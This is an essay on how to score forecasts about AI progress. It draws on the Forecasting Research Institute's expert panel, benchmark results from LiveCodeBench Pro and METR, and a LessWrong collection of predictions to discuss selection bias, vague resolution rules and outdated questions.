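The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run a panel on AI since June 2025. The institute writes the questions and the rules for settling them, and publishes the forecasts before the outcomes are known. The panel includes computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also collects forecasts from members of the public and from superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first results.

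In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

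The forecast was too low, but the result depends on very few problems. A commenter pointed out that the set had 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5. A score of 14% would have meant about 2. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved only one problem each, 3 different problems in total. The question is also about the best score by any system, and when many systems take a short test, the top score is usually partly due to luck.

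A second forecast came close to failing even sooner. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about a measure by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The measure is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need for them. The best model had reached 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

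These results support the institute's conclusion, and the institute had found the same problem on three other benchmarks in an earlier paper. But both results arrived early, and Lehmann's simulation showed that early results tend to favor fast progress. Scoring all the questions for 2026 together in January 2027 would be a fairer test.

One forecaster, who posted on the blog Planned Obsolescence, registered predictions in December 2024 about what would happen by the end of 2025. They turned out somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. The forecaster had the impression of having made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, but couldn't be sure because they hadn't registered those forecasts.

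### The LessWrong collection

Taylor scored forecasts about 2025 and also recorded forecasts people made that year about later dates. By our count there are 74 of these later forecasts, including 17 for 2026, and the latest date is 2050. Taylor chose which ones to include and preferred specific, near-term ones, but could not have selected them because they failed, since their outcomes were not yet known.

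Some predictions are about work that agents might do. One is that AI won't substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. In another, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives 2028 as his median date for AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email.

Publishing the list early also let people correct it before anyone knew who would benefit. A reader asked where the 2035 date on a forecast by the research group Forethought came from, and Taylor replaced it with one that fit. Another forecaster pointed out that their own forecast hadn't expired yet and that the original had given it a probability of about 75%.

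The list has no rules for deciding the verdicts. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, but the entry includes no required success rate. In May, the Mythos preview could handle tasks of only about three hours by METR's 80% standard. A scorer who accepted success half the time would use a longer figure for the same model and might reach the opposite verdict. Taylor could still add a rule about success rates for the forecasts about 2027 and later, ideally after asking the speakers what they meant.

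### Objections to fixed lists

People who write questions also choose which claims to include, and their choices can be biased even when they don't know the outcomes. If bold claims fail more often than cautious ones, a collector who prefers bold claims will find too high a share refuted, even after registering the collection years in advance. A scorer made the same error by quoting too many of the prolific critic's claims.

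Registering the claims in advance prevents the collector from choosing them based on the results, but the collector can still choose them on any other basis unless they are drawn at random from a broad list. Questions about the future don't come from such a list. The best substitute we can suggest is to have skeptics and optimists each nominate tasks, then draw the same number at random from each set.

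The people who write the questions can also misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Its report first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. These differ, because someone who expects 55% of the panel to choose "slow" might be 90% sure that "slow" will get the most votes. The institute corrected the report after readers complained, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Readers could notice the mistake only because the institute had published the exact question.

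Another objection is that people speak differently when they expect a score. Marcus publishes a list of predictions every year and reports that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct. His next list, *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, begins with the prediction that artificial general intelligence won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, which he admits will no longer surprise many people. We can't use a list like this to judge how accurate his newsletter is from week to week.

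Registering the rules for old claims avoids this problem, since the critics have already made them. With new claims, the scorer can publish only the hash and keep the names secret until the scoring day. But we don't think caution is always bad. A critic who adds a date and a test to a claim makes it more useful, even if it is also safer. The scorer just needs to state on the scorecard that it covers predictions people made in order to be scored.

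Survey forecasts also differ from the public statements that many readers want judged. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings by heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence. The panel's record, good or bad, therefore doesn't count for or against the people who gave those warnings.

A question inspired by a public statement can test a different claim. The economist Tyler Cowen told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that companies run by two or three people with AIs would be worth a billion dollars in about two and a half years, and Altman thought it could happen sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The experts were considering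 three companies instead of one and ten times the value, so their forecast doesn't show that they disagreed with Cowen. A scorer who wants to compare a panel with a public figure should ask the panel about that person's own claim, with the same threshold and deadline.

Finally, tasks go out of date. When Brooks made predictions about flying cars, he meant vehicles that could also drive on a road. Companies now use the term for electric aircraft that take off vertically and can't drive. The 2016 survey has no questions about language-model agents because they didn't exist yet. A scorer who updates an old task to keep it interesting is choosing what to score again, with some knowledge of what happened.

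We would score the old list as written and add a new batch every January, with a separate result for each batch. The registration should also include rules for tests that change or disappear. LiveCodeBench Pro regularly gets new problems, so a model could score 33% on one set and less on the next. The institute's question uses the highest score, so later sets can't lower the result. If a company stops running a test before anyone has settled a claim about it, the scorer could void the claim, provided the registration included this rule before anyone knew which side would benefit.
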